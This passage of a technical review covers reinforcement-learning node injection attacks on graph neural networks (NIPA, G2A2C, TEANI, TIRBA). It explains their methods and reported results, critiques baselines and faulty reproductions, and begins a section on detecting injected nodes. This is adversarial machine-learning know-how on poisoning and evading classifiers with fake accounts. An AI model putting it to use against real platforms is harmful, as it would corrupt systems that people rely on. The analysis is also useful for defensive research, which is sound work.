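where $V'$ contains the real and injected nodes. Different graphs can have the same average. Suppose two real nodes have identical features, but one has a single neighbour and the other has 25. In a version of structure2vec with two rounds and no ReLU step, linking an injected node to either of them produces exactly the same average, because the average only registers that a node with those features has gained a link. The first link is likely to do much more damage, and the two graphs offer different opportunities for the next step.

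Allen and colleagues give a four-state example in which merging two states into one, B, breaks the Markov property. An agent that acts at random and takes a particular action in B reaches state A half the time. But if it has just come from A by the other action, it always returns to A. The history therefore matters, which it did not before the merger. They also cite a result that such a mismatch can lead some learning algorithms to make arbitrarily many mistakes when the policy changes, as it does throughout training.

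NIPA recovers part of the lost information because its networks also receive the separate vector of each node they score. Each vector describes the node's immediate surroundings but not, for example, which distant parts of the graph the attack has already covered. Sun and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

### Q-learning and the Bellman equation

Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state. The value $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knew these values could always take the action with the highest value, without needing to plan.

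For example, suppose an attacker has three links to add and is choosing between links A and B for the first. A brings a reward of +1, but no later link helps, so the next two rewards are −1 each. B brings −1, but the next two links can then bring +1 each. Working backwards from the last step with a discount of 0.9 gives the following values.

| First link | Value of the third step | Value of the second step | Value of the first step |
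|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 | 1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −0.71 |
| B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | −1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.71 |

A greedy attacker would take A for its immediate reward, while the Q-values favour B. Every entry is the reward for one step plus 0.9 times the best value available at the next step. This rule is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a').$$

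In practice the agent cannot work backwards, because it doesn't know the rewards until it has tried the links. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one after every step:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The bracket contains the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference that each update corrects. If the estimate for B is 0, the next state's best estimate is 1.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, trying B moves its estimate halfway from 0 to 0.71, which is about 0.36. The update uses the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one, so the agent can try random links and still learn the value of good ones.

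When a problem is small, Q-learning can use a table with one entry for every state and action. On Cora-ML, however, the number of ways to place 159 links has almost 500 digits, so NIPA uses deep Q-networks instead. These are neural networks that take a description of the state and action and output an estimated value. They can estimate values for graphs the agent has never seen, as long as those graphs resemble ones it has seen.

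### How NIPA chooses a link

One complete run of the attack is an episode. It proceeds as follows:

1. Add the injected nodes without links. Give each one the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, and a random label.
2. Compute the vectors for the current graph, its nodes and the injected labels.
3. Score every injected node with the first network and pick one.
4. Score every node in the graph with the second network, pick a neighbour and add the link.
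5. Score every possible label with the third network and give the best one to the injected node from step 3.
6. Retrain the surrogate model on the new graph and compute the reward.
7. Store the step in memory and use a sample of stored steps to update the networks.
8. Return to step 2 until the link budget runs out.

The agent can change the label of an injected node whenever it picks that node again, but it cannot remove a link.

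Splitting the action into three choices saves a great deal of calculation. With 1% more nodes, Cora-ML has 28 injected nodes, 2,838 nodes in all and 7 labels. An agent that compared complete actions would have to score

$$28 \times 2{,}838 \times 7 = 556{,}248$$

combinations at every step, including a few useless ones such as linking a node to itself. NIPA scores $28 + 2{,}838 + 7 = 2{,}873$, about 194 times fewer. Almost all of these are possible neighbours, so the cost still grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

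The three networks have the same form. The second, for instance, computes

$$Q^{(2)}(s_t, u, v) = W_1\,\sigma\left(W_2\left[\,e(s_t) \,\|\, e(u) \,\|\, e(v)\,\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is the injected node, $v$ is a possible neighbour, and $e(s_t)$ describes the state. The first network leaves out $v$, and the third replaces it with a vector for the label.

Choosing in sequence need not lead to a worse action. Dai, Li and colleagues, who devised the split for pairs of nodes, link their two networks by the equations

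$$Q_1(s_t, u) = \max_v Q_2(s_t, u, v), \qquad Q_2(s_t, u, v) = r_t + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_1(s_{t+1}, u').$$

The value of picking $u$ is therefore the value of the best link $u$ can have. If both networks are exact, picking $u$ first and $v$ second gives the same link as comparing every pair. But if the first network underestimates a node's value, the agent will miss all of that node's links, however good they are. In NIPA this probably does little harm early on, because the injected nodes start with similar features and no links, so they are almost interchangeable.

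The guarantee does not hold for NIPA's third choice, the label. The most harmful label may depend on the new neighbour, but the network that sets the label does not take that neighbour into account. If the equations of RL-S2V were extended by one stage, the value of a neighbour would be the best value among the labels. Since the label values do not depend on the neighbour, every neighbour would get the same score. Sun and colleagues write one loss for the complete action and don't explain how it applies to each network. They could avoid the problem by training all three networks towards the same target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

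### Training the networks

The agent learns by reducing the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2\right].$$

The replay memory $\mathcal{M}$ stores the agent's past steps. Successive graphs differ by one link and one label, so training on them in order would give the networks many nearly identical examples in a row. The agent instead draws stored steps at random, which mixes early and late stages of different episodes. It can also learn from the same step more than once, which is useful when each new step requires retraining a surrogate model.

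The target contains $\hat{Q}$, an older copy of the networks that the agent replaces only at fixed intervals so that the target does not change with every update. Sun and colleagues also clip the error to between −1 and 1 so that a single bad estimate cannot cause a very large update.

To explore, the agent makes a random choice with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the option with the highest estimated value. It applies this rule separately to the injected node, the neighbour and the label, so it can pick a neighbour at random and still choose the label by estimated value. Sun and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments Q-learning was more stable than advantage actor-critic, which trains a policy directly alongside an estimate of its value. Dai, Li and colleagues report the same.

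### Accuracy results

Sun and colleagues attacked a GCN on the largest connected component of each of three graphs, Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed. They used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table shows the GCN's accuracy after training on graphs with 1% or 10% more nodes.

| Attack | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | Pubmed, 1% | Pubmed, 10% |
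|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.30% | 77.30% | 85.38% | 85.38% | 85.55% | 85.55% |
| Random links | 75.82% | 71.47% | 84.01% | 75.64% | 84.91% | 77.02% |
| Degree-proportional links | 75.78% | 68.14% | 82.72% | 77.38% | 84.87% | 76.21% |
| Fast gradient attack | 71.29% | 66.88% | 82.05% | 76.23% | 84.20% | 75.49% |
| NIPA, random labels | 71.90% | 63.01% | 80.42% | 72.06% | 84.12% | 70.42% |
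| NIPA | 70.10% | 62.02% | 79.02% | 69.81% | 82.42% | 69.01% |

NIPA was the strongest attack on every graph, including at the intermediate budgets of 2% and 5%. Its advantage over random injection is clearest when few nodes are injected. On Cora-ML, random links and labels did about a fifth of NIPA's damage at 1% but almost two thirds at 10%. At 10%, much of the harm seems to come from training on 281 injected nodes with arbitrary labels.

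Letting the agent choose the labels, rather than assigning them at random, lowered accuracy further in all twelve comparisons, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Each of these gaps is smaller than the standard deviation of the random-label results, though their consistent direction suggests a small but real effect. On Cora-ML with 10% more nodes, choosing the links accounts for 3.6 points of NIPA's advantage over random injection, and choosing the labels for 2.3.

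The random-label variant is also more realistic, since few attackers can choose training labels. But it still assumes that every injected node enters the training set with a label, and most new accounts on a platform would not have one.

Sun and colleagues say the injected nodes were present only during training. If they removed these nodes before testing, all of the damage came from changes to the model's weights. The figures would then leave out the direct effect of an injected neighbour on a prediction, and NIPA might do more harm on a platform where the fake accounts stay in place.

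The baselines were fairly weak. The fast gradient attack was designed to change links between existing nodes, so Sun and colleagues had to start it from degree-proportional links. Sun and colleagues also did not compare against the greedy node injection attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2018. The surrogate and victim models were both GCNs, which favours the attacker.

In further tests on Citeseer and Cora-ML, accuracy fell sharply as the average number of links per injected node rose from 3 to 10. NIPA also became more effective when Sun and colleagues first deleted up to 90% of the original links. The 2024 survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* highlights this result, which fits the averaging argument made earlier.

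### Features outside the agent's control

NIPA fixes the fake nodes' features before the agent makes its first choice, and the agent cannot change them. Sun and colleagues suggest optimising the features as future work.

The same kind of decision process can produce features if each action switches on one feature. In *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), the injected node links only to the target node, and the agent picks its features until a feature budget runs out. That attack has the opposite limitation, because the agent cannot choose the link. Later methods often choose both in sequence, but Lan and Yuan warn that generating the features before the links may weaken the coordination between the two.

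### What the sign of the reward leaves out

NIPA's reward depends only on whether the surrogate's error rate, written $\mathcal{A}_t$ at step $t$, rises, so a link that causes one new error gets the same reward as a link that causes ten. In the earlier example with links A and B, suppose the surrogate starts with 100 correct predictions. Link A might reduce them to 90, after which nothing changes. Link B might leave them at 100, and the next two links might reduce them to 99 and then 98. These outcomes give the rewards in the example, so the agent prefers B, although A leads to five times as many errors.

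The agent can earn a positive total reward without making progress. If one step removes ten errors and each of the next ten steps restores one, the discounted rewards add up to about 4.9, even though the surrogate is only as accurate as it was at the start.

Rewarding the size of each change would avoid both problems. Without a discount, the rewards would add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\mathcal{A}_{t+1} - \mathcal{A}_t) = \mathcal{A}_T - \mathcal{A}_0,$$

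which is the total rise in the error rate and so matches the attacker's goal exactly. Sun and colleagues chose the sign because accuracy often differs little between consecutive graphs, and they expected rewards based on the error rate itself to make training unstable. They say that preliminary experiments supported their choice but give no figures. An attacker could also limit the problem by keeping the most harmful graph from all episodes, whatever reward it earned.

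Using the sign also makes the reward sensitive to chance. Cora-ML has 281 validation nodes. Retraining the surrogate from different random weights can change a few of their predicted labels, and a difference of one node is enough to turn the reward from −1 into +1.

The preprint computes the reward on these validation nodes, while the published version uses the training nodes. The second choice seems worse because the surrogate has just been trained on those nodes and will probably classify most of them correctly even when its accuracy on other nodes has fallen, so the agent would often see no change.

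### The cost of retraining

In a poisoning attack, the attacker can measure a link's effect only after training a model on the graph that contains it. DeepRobust, an open-source library with its own version of NIPA, retrains the surrogate after every link and label. Its example script, *test nipa*, sets the number of episodes to 10,000. With 159 links per episode on Cora-ML, this requires 1.59 million training runs, or about 18 days at one second each. Adding 10% more nodes to the graph would require about 1,600 links per episode, and the same number of episodes would take half a year. An attacker could update the old weights instead of retraining from scratch, but the reward would then depend partly on earlier graphs, and the process would no longer be Markov.

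The largest graph that Sun and colleagues attacked, Pubmed, has 19,717 nodes. On the KDD Cup graph, injecting 500 nodes with 100 links each would take 50,000 steps per episode. The networks would score about 660,000 options at each step, or 33 billion per episode. Retraining after every link would add 50,000 training runs on that graph. TDGIA avoids this retraining because it is an evasion attack.

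### Attempts to reproduce NIPA

Chen, Yang and colleagues left NIPA out of their experiments partly because Sun and colleagues had not released code and partly because adapting NIPA to evasion would have meant redesigning the decision process. Tao and colleagues matched the published results on Citeseer, but only with the decimal features described earlier.

DeepRobust's developers warn in their example script that they have not reproduced NIPA's performance. Their code contains at least one error. In *Issues related to graph injection attacks on NIPA*, a user pointed out that the code takes its list of injected nodes from the end of the original graph, and a maintainer agreed that there was a bug. The agent would then add links between real nodes, which would make this a graph modification attack.

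The functions that start a new episode also fail to reset the last measured accuracy. The program therefore compares the accuracy after the first link of each episode with the accuracy on the fully attacked graph from the previous episode, so that link will nearly always receive a reward of −1, however harmful it is. Poor results from this code are weak evidence against Sun and colleagues' method.

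## Black-box attacks with actor-critic reinforcement learning

An evasion attack avoids the retraining that makes NIPA slow, because the victim model stays fixed. The attacker can add a link, query the model and immediately see how its prediction scores change. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduces G2A2C, a reinforcement learning attack for this setting. It attacks one target node at a time and chooses both the features and the links of the injected node. The attacker needs the graph's links and features and the victim model's scores, but no surrogate model.

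### Actor, critic and advantage

The "A2C" in the name stands for advantage actor-critic. Q-learning estimates the value of every available action and takes the best. An actor-critic agent instead has a network called the actor, which gives each action a probability, and it draws an action at random from these. Another network, the critic, estimates the total reward to expect from the current state. After the episode, the agent computes the advantage of each action,

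$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = R_t - V(s_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t} r_j,$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward that actually followed and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate. G2A2C sets the discount $\gamma$ to 0.95. The actor's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log p(a_t \mid s_t)\; \mathrm{Adv}_t,$$

so training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

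Suppose the actor gives each of three links a probability of 1/3. The agent picks one and receives a total reward of 0.56, while the critic predicted 0.30. The advantage is 0.26, and a training step of size 1 raises the chosen link's probability to 0.39. If the reward had been 0.10, the advantage would have been −0.20 and the probability would have fallen to 0.29. Without the critic, both rewards would have made the link more likely, because both are positive. Subtracting the critic's prediction matters because targets differ in difficulty. Almost any injected node can flip a target that has one link and an uncertain label, so a high reward there is weak evidence of a good choice.

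Ju and colleagues preferred actor-critic learning because Q-learning has to find the action with the highest value, and each action in their attack is a complete set of features. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a forerunner called GA2C, gives the example of choosing 20 features out of 1,000, which allows more than $10^{41}$ combinations. The actor outputs one score per feature in a single pass, and the agent draws all the features at once, without comparing the combinations.

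This argument rules out Q-learning only if the agent must choose all the features in one action. An agent that picked features one at a time would have at most 1,000 options per step, fewer than the 2,838 neighbours that NIPA's Q-network scores on Cora-ML. Sun and colleagues also found Q-learning more stable than A2C in their setting.

### One G2A2C episode

The episode starts with the features. A two-layer graph network reads the target's surroundings, which are all the nodes within two links. It combines their vectors into one, joins this to the target's own vector and computes a positive score $z_i$ for every feature. With binary data, the injected node gets

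$$x_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \ln z_i + G_i \ge 0, \qquad x_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $G_i$ is the Gumbel noise described earlier. (This is a simpler way of writing the published formula, which rounds a sigmoid.) Feature $i$ is therefore on with probability $1 - e^{-z_i}$, or about 10% for a score of 0.1 and 63% for a score of 1. Because the agent rounds the features before it queries the victim model, the model only ever receives zeros and ones. With continuous data, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and the agent draws the values from a normal distribution.

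A penalty during training discourages injected nodes that differ too much from real ones. For binary data, it takes the ratio of the injected feature vector's size to that of the real ones, subtracts the budget $\beta_f$, and squares the result. The main experiments set $\beta_f$ to 0. Taken literally, this would favour a node with no features, so 0 presumably means no departure from the real average. Either way, an injected node can exceed the average if the extra damage outweighs the penalty.

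Next, the agent draws a link. If $h_j$ is the vector of candidate node $j$ and $x$ holds the new features, the probabilities are

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(h_j w_1 + x w_2 + A_{tj}\right),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights and $A_{tj}$ is 1 if $j$ is a neighbour of the target $t$. This last term steers the link towards places from which a two-layer model can pick up the injected node. It multiplies a neighbour's weight in the draw by $e$, or about 2.7. If the target has four neighbours among 30 candidates with equal scores, the chance of linking to one of the four rises from 13% to 29%. The target itself gets the bonus only if its row of the adjacency matrix includes a link to itself. In the forerunner, leaving out the bonus hardly changed the final results but made training noticeably longer.

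The formula is flawed because the features of an unconnected injected node cannot influence which real node it links to. The term $x w_2$ is the same for every candidate, and a softmax is unaffected by a constant added to all its inputs. The features affect later choices only after the first link, when they spread into the vectors of other nodes. The generator can still learn features that suit the links the agent usually picks, but in a test with one link, the choice of link cannot depend on the features.

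Finally, the agent queries the victim model. The reward is the rise in cross-entropy loss, measured against the label the model gave the target before the attack, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. If that label's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92 and the reward is 0.56. The agent gets an extra reward if the predicted label changes. Creating the node earns no immediate reward, but the choice of features is credited with later rewards, discounted by one step. The episode ends when the label changes or the budget runs out.

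Unlike NIPA's, these rewards reflect the size of each change. In the forerunner, Ju and colleagues tested a version that rewarded only changes in accuracy. With three injected nodes per target on Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 71.3% with this reward and 57.1% with the normal one. On Pubmed the figures were 59.8% and 52.8%. Most links don't flip a label by themselves, so the agent learned little from them. A platform that revealed labels but no scores would probably weaken G2A2C in the same way.

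### Results with one node and one link

In the main experiment, each target gets one injected node with one link. The victim model is a two-layer GCN, as is the surrogate for attacks that need one. Nettack is a graph modification attack that Ju and colleagues restricted to the injected node's links. The table shows misclassification rates averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-products | Reddit |
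|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4% | 21.1% | 21.9% | 24.3% | 8.5% |
| NIPA | 18.6% | 21.1% | 21.9% | 25.9% | 12.5% |
| NIPA's links, G2A2C's features | 25.3% | 33.5% | 45.0% | 65.3% | 44.2% |
| Nettack's links, random features | 24.3% | 32.1% | 46.7% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Nettack's links, G2A2C's features | 27.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 78.6% | 63.2% |
| AFGSM | 26.3% | 38.6% | 65.8% | 74.9% | 45.8% |
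| TDGIA | 29.5% | 44.2% | 67.2% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| G-NIA | 24.3% | 36.5% | 68.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| G2A2C | 36.3% | 49.4% | 74.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

G2A2C had the highest rate on all five graphs, and on three others that Ju and colleagues tested. NIPA's near-zero effect is not a fair measure of the attack, because Sun and colleagues designed it to poison a training set by injecting many labelled nodes, and labels have no effect when the attacker injects a node after training. Ju and colleagues also took some of their baselines from DeepRobust, so their NIPA figures probably come from DeepRobust's faulty version of the attack.

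NIPA's features were a large part of the problem. Replacing them with G2A2C's features, while choosing links the same way, raised the rate on ogbn-products from 25.9% to 65.3%, so NIPA's links must have reached the target or a neighbour fairly often. Better links can help about as much, since Nettack's links reached 63.3% with random features.

The earlier work includes a cleaner test of how features and links combine. Each target gets three injected nodes, each with about as many links as an average real node. The table lists the GCN's accuracy.

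| Features | Links | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Random | Random | 80.2% | 69.1% | 77.2% |
| Learned | Random, near the target | 75.8% | 63.1% | 70.9% |
| Random | Learned | 76.3% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| Learned | Learned | 57.1% | 51.8% | 52.8% |

On Cora, the attack lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with learned features alone, 5.2 points with learned links alone, and 24.4 points with both. The agent learned the two parts together, so replacing one put the other in conditions it had not been trained for. The test may therefore understate how useful each part would be if the attacker trained it separately.

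G2A2C's advantage over G-NIA depends on the type of feature. It led by 12 or 13 points on Cora and Citeseer, where the features are binary, but by only 4.1 points on Reddit. Tao and colleagues reported 99.90% for G-NIA on the same Reddit sample, above G2A2C's 98.7%, although they used a different trained GCN. The two G-NIA results on Reddit therefore differ by more than G2A2C's lead.

Ju and colleagues attribute their results to not using a surrogate model, since a surrogate can mislead the attacker when its design differs from the victim's. If that were the main reason, G2A2C's lead should grow when the victim is not a GCN. The next table gives its lead over TDGIA in percentage points.

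| Victim model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, same design as the surrogate | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| SGC | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| GAT | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| APPNP | 7.3 | 4.2 | 13.3 |

G2A2C's lead over TDGIA grew in only two of the nine cases where the target model was not a GCN. On Cora, TDGIA's rate was almost the same for GAT (28.3%) and APPNP (29.1%) as for the GCN (29.5%). A mismatched surrogate therefore explains little of the difference, except perhaps for APPNP on Pubmed. G2A2C may lead because it searches binary features better.

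The two versions of the attack also differ widely in strength. With three injected nodes per target, G2A2C lowered the GCN's accuracy to around 10% on every graph, according to Ju and colleagues, while GA2C left it above 50%. The later version uses larger networks and a different feature penalty, but no experiment shows which change caused the difference.

### Zhao and Zhang: one feature at a time

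Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the choice of links to gain finer control over features. Their attack, TEANI, always links the injected node to the target. The agent then switches on one new feature per step and queries the victim model each time. The reward is again the rise in loss, with a bonus when the label changes. The agent stops as soon as the attack succeeds, so it adds no more features than it needs. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* had used much the same procedure in 2023 to force a chosen label, but Zhao and Zhang do not compare TEANI with that attack.

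Choosing words one at a time means the actor-critic agent doesn't have to choose among $10^{41}$ feature combinations at once. On Cora, it has at most 1,433 options at each step, and it can observe the effect of one word before choosing the next. The agent must also stop when it has used up its steps, which enforces the feature budget.

TEANI trains its actor with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Standard A2C normally uses each action for one update, because the policy has changed afterwards. PPO uses the same actions for several updates and limits how far they can move the policy. If $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, the loss is

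$$-\min\left(\rho\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{Adv}\right),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. For example, an action with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.20 gives no further gradient once its probability has passed 0.22. Reusing actions in this way should save queries, although Zhao and Zhang report no count.

With one injected node and one link, TEANI raised the misclassification rate of a GCN on Cora from 18.4% to 59.7%, while G2A2C reached 36.3%. Even with fewer than ten words per injected node, the rate was above 40%. TEANI's advantage nearly disappeared against APPNP, where it reached 39.5% on Cora and 48.5% on Citeseer, compared with 36.4% and 48.0% for G2A2C.

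Zhao and Zhang's figures for G2A2C, TDGIA and G-NIA on Cora and Citeseer are identical to those of Ju and colleagues, so they probably reused them. This wouldn't matter if the victim models were equally accurate, as they seem to be on Cora. On Citeseer, however, Zhao and Zhang's GCN misclassified 28.7% of nodes before any attack, compared with 21.1% for Ju and colleagues. Comparing the increase in misclassification each attack caused, rather than the final rate, reduces TEANI's apparent lead on Citeseer from 14.8 points to 7.2.

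Zhao and Zhang base the "highly imperceptible" claim in their title on a feature budget, set to the average number of features of a real node, and on a training penalty that keeps the target similar to its neighbourhood. They illustrate the result with two injected nodes, one with five features and one with a single feature. But a document with one word could look suspicious, and they ran no detector on the injected nodes.

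### TIRBA

TIRBA, which Lan and Yuan published in July 2026, returns to A2C and to choosing all the features at once. Lan and Yuan want a fake node's features and links to match better than in earlier attacks. The flaw in G2A2C's link formula is an example of a poor match, though they do not mention that flaw.

Their actor processes the target's surroundings with two graph attention networks (GATs), one for features and one for links. Each network's second layer takes the first-layer outputs of both networks, joined together, plus a vector for the target. A nonlinear network then scores additional links using the results and the fake node's finished features. The features can therefore change the ranking of the candidates, which they cannot do in G2A2C because its scoring formula is linear.

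To narrow the search for features, TIRBA moves them towards the class that the victim model considers second most likely for the target, much as LPGIA does with a surrogate. The attacker averages the features of accessible nodes in that class to get a centre $c$, and adds it to the actor's scores $z$:

$$x = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{z + \alpha c + g}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the strength of the guidance, $g$ is Gumbel noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose three words all have a score of −2 and occur in 30%, 2% and 10% of the documents in the second class. With $\alpha = 5$, $\tau = 1$ and no noise, their values become 0.38, 0.13 and 0.18, compared with 0.12 for each without guidance. The agent therefore starts with words typical of the class and learns from rewards which of them work.

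The critic receives the target's vector $h_t$, the average vector $h_n$ of its original neighbours, and the difference $h_t - h_n$. An injected node with unusual features pulls $h_t$ away from $h_n$. A network could compute the difference from the other two vectors, but including it may make this gap easier to learn. The attack does not use the critic after training.

Lan and Yuan tested 16 combinations of victim model and graph, and TIRBA caused the highest misclassification rate in all of them. The table shows the results for a GCN. GCIA is a gradient-based attack that uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones.

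| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.80% | 21.50% | 31.60% | 23.70% |
| Random | 23.66% | 22.83% | 37.00% | 62.80% |
| TDGIA | 28.60% | 25.84% | 41.22% | 70.00% |
| G2A2C | 33.10% | 35.21% | 53.70% | 81.24% |
| GCIA | 34.52% | 28.26% | 45.60% | 77.86% |
| Projected gradient descent | 47.97% | 52.38% | 58.60% | 69.22% |
| TIRBA | 63.80% | 58.93% | 73.98% | 88.76% |

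All these attacks use one injected node and one link, and TIRBA always spends its first link on the target. The table therefore compares ways of making features and does not test TIRBA's choice of neighbours. It also barely involves a sequence of decisions, because the episode ends once the agent has chosen the features. Lan and Yuan report that the misclassification rate rises and then levels off as they allow more links, but they don't compare learned links with random ones.

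When Lan and Yuan removed the parts of TIRBA one by one on Cora and Citeseer, removing the class guidance reduced the attack's performance the most. This leaves unclear how much the attack needs reinforcement learning. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Cora, using the most frequent features of the desired class caused much of the damage without any optimisation. Lan and Yuan did not test the natural baseline, injected nodes with only the typical features of the second class.

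It is also unclear whether TIRBA's nodes could exist in the graphs with binary features. The sigmoid produces values between 0 and 1, and the published method has no rounding step. The stated budget limits how many features may be above zero, but a sigmoid's output is always above zero, so read literally, the budget would have to allow every injected node all 1,433 words in Cora. Training penalises the sum of the values instead. A node with a value of 0.0126 for every word would have a sum of 18, about the number of words in an average Cora document.

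In a linear model with a strict limit on the sum of the feature values, fractions would give the attacker no advantage, because switching the most harmful words fully on would do the most damage. But TIRBA's limit is only a penalty, and Lan and Yuan do not report how large the sums were. The results on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML would be more convincing with rounded features.

TIRBA is also not clearly stronger than TEANI, which Lan and Yuan cite but leave out of their comparison. Against a GCN, TIRBA's published rates are higher on all three graphs that both papers use. Against GAT, TEANI's are higher on Cora (58.0% against 51.08%) and Citeseer (70.4% against 64.14%), and its features are truly binary. The comparison can also depend heavily on the victim model. Against APPNP on Cora, TIRBA reached 68.72% and TEANI 39.5%, but Lan and Yuan's APPNP model already misclassified 31.40% of nodes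 before the attack, compared with 15.0% for Zhao and Zhang's.

### Comparison with simpler attacks

The three attacks differ in what the agent decides and in how much it costs to try out one injected node with one link.

| | G2A2C | TEANI | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary features | Rounded | Switched on one by one | No rounding described |
| Single link | Learned | Fixed to the target | Fixed to the target |
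| Queries per attempt, after one on the clean graph | 1 | Up to one per feature | 1 |
| Total training queries | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Defended models in the original tests | None | None | None |

The most important missing figure is the total number of queries, because these attacks learn from the victim model. The predecessor of G2A2C trained until accuracy had not improved for 100 epochs, and its test set had 1,000 nodes. If each epoch attacks every test node once, those 100 epochs alone take at least 100,000 queries. Each query needs a new node injected into the original graph, so on a real platform the attacker would also have to delete the fake account after each attempt. Kohli and Sikdar criticise G2A2C for the number of queries and amount of training it needs, and their own attack needs one query.

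Projected gradient descent beat G2A2C in ten of Lan and Yuan's 16 comparisons, including three of the four with a GCN, so their results don't suggest that reinforcement learning is generally better than following gradients. They don't specify whether projected gradient descent used the victim model's gradients or a surrogate's. Using the victim's would have given it an advantage over TIRBA, which would make TIRBA's higher rates more impressive. But their version of projected gradient descent may also have been weak. Tao and colleagues' OPTI, which does use the victim's gradients, reached 86.97% on Citeseer with one injected node, one link and an average number of features. Projected gradient descent reached 58.60% and TIRBA 73.98%, although the two papers prepared the data differently.

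On Pubmed, random injection, which uses neither gradients nor learning, raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 23.70% to 62.80%. This is 60% of the rise that TIRBA achieved. A likely reason is that the random feature values are much larger than the word weights of real Pubmed documents.

G2A2C performed poorly in the only test that gave a reinforcement learning attack an explicit query limit. Liu and colleagues allowed it the same maximum number of queries per node as QUGIA, their Bayesian search. With 5% more nodes, undefended models kept 96.5% of their original performance on Citeseer and 97.4% on Pubmed under G2A2C, compared with 83.5% and 82.0% under QUGIA. TDGIA, which sends the victim no queries, also did more damage than G2A2C on both graphs. Liu and colleagues explain that G2A2C can't spread a shared budget well over many targets because it attacks one node at a time. The limit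 may also have stopped G2A2C's training too early, whereas QUGIA has no networks to train.

Liu and colleagues also tested G2A2C on three defended models, which the original paper had not done. On the binary version of Citeseer, the defended models kept 99.7% of their performance. The attack was more effective with continuous features. On Pubmed, the defended models kept 93.5% of their performance, less than the undefended ones, but kept 99.6% under TDGIA. This may be because G2A2C limits how far its features can stray from the real distribution, and these defences look for dissimilar neighbours. No comparable results exist for TEANI or TIRBA.

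Similar problems affect research on graph modification attacks. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven such attacks and found that authors often test a new attack under better conditions than its baselines. They also found that the usual choice of targets includes too few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. In their own tests, they tuned every victim model and made sure the targets included the nodes with the most links.

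One comparison of attacks added a simple baseline that changes links according to the nodes' degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate. When each attack could change one link on Cora after training, the baseline flipped an ordinary GCN's predictions for 13.20% of the targets, compared with 32.13% for the best attack. Against GNNGuard, a homophily defender, the results were closer, at 6.27% and 8.40%, and on Citeseer the baseline tied for first place. The equivalent injection attack would link the target to a new node with the most common features of the target's second most likely class. None of the papers on G2A2C, TEANI and TIRBA includes this baseline.

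## What gives injected nodes away, and how attacks hide it

An injected node that can change a prediction may still be easy to find, and a defender who finds it can delete it before it does any harm. The defender can check the statistics of the whole graph and each node's number of links, features, and similarity to its neighbours. Attacks usually hide only some of these signs.

### Whole-graph statistics

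Sun and colleagues measured how much their poisoning attack, NIPA, changes a graph as a whole. The table shows their averages for Cora-ML, which they label Cora here.

| Statistic | Clean graph | 1% more nodes | 10% more nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.397 | 0.404 | 0.463 |
| Average distance between nodes, in links | 6.31 | 6.06 | 6.14 |
| Entropy of the degree distribution | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
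| Power-law exponent | 1.885 | 1.868 | 1.840 |
| Triangles | 1,558 | 1,566 | 1,612 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every node has the same number of links and close to 1 if a few nodes have nearly all of them. A triangle is a set of three nodes that all link to each other.

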